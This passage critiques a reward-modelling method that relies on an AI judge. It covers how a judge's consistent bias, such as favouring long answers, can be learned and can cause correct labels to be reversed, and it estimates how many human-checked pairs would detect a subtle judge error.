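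The method is vulnerable to a judge that makes the same kind of error throughout the data. If the judge usually favours long answers, the reward model learns that pattern with high confidence. The few pairs where the judge correctly picked the short answer then look like errors, and the system may reverse them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

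Checking a judge against human raters on 100 pairs is enough to show that it has misunderstood the task, but not to detect a subtler fault. If individual raters depart from the majority one time in six, a judge that always matched the majority would disagree with them on about 17 of the 100 pairs. A judge with a consistent error on 5% of pairs would disagree on about 20, and the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, the expected numbers are 333 and 400, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Those checks would cost $2,600, and reading the disagreements could also show what the judge keeps getting wrong.
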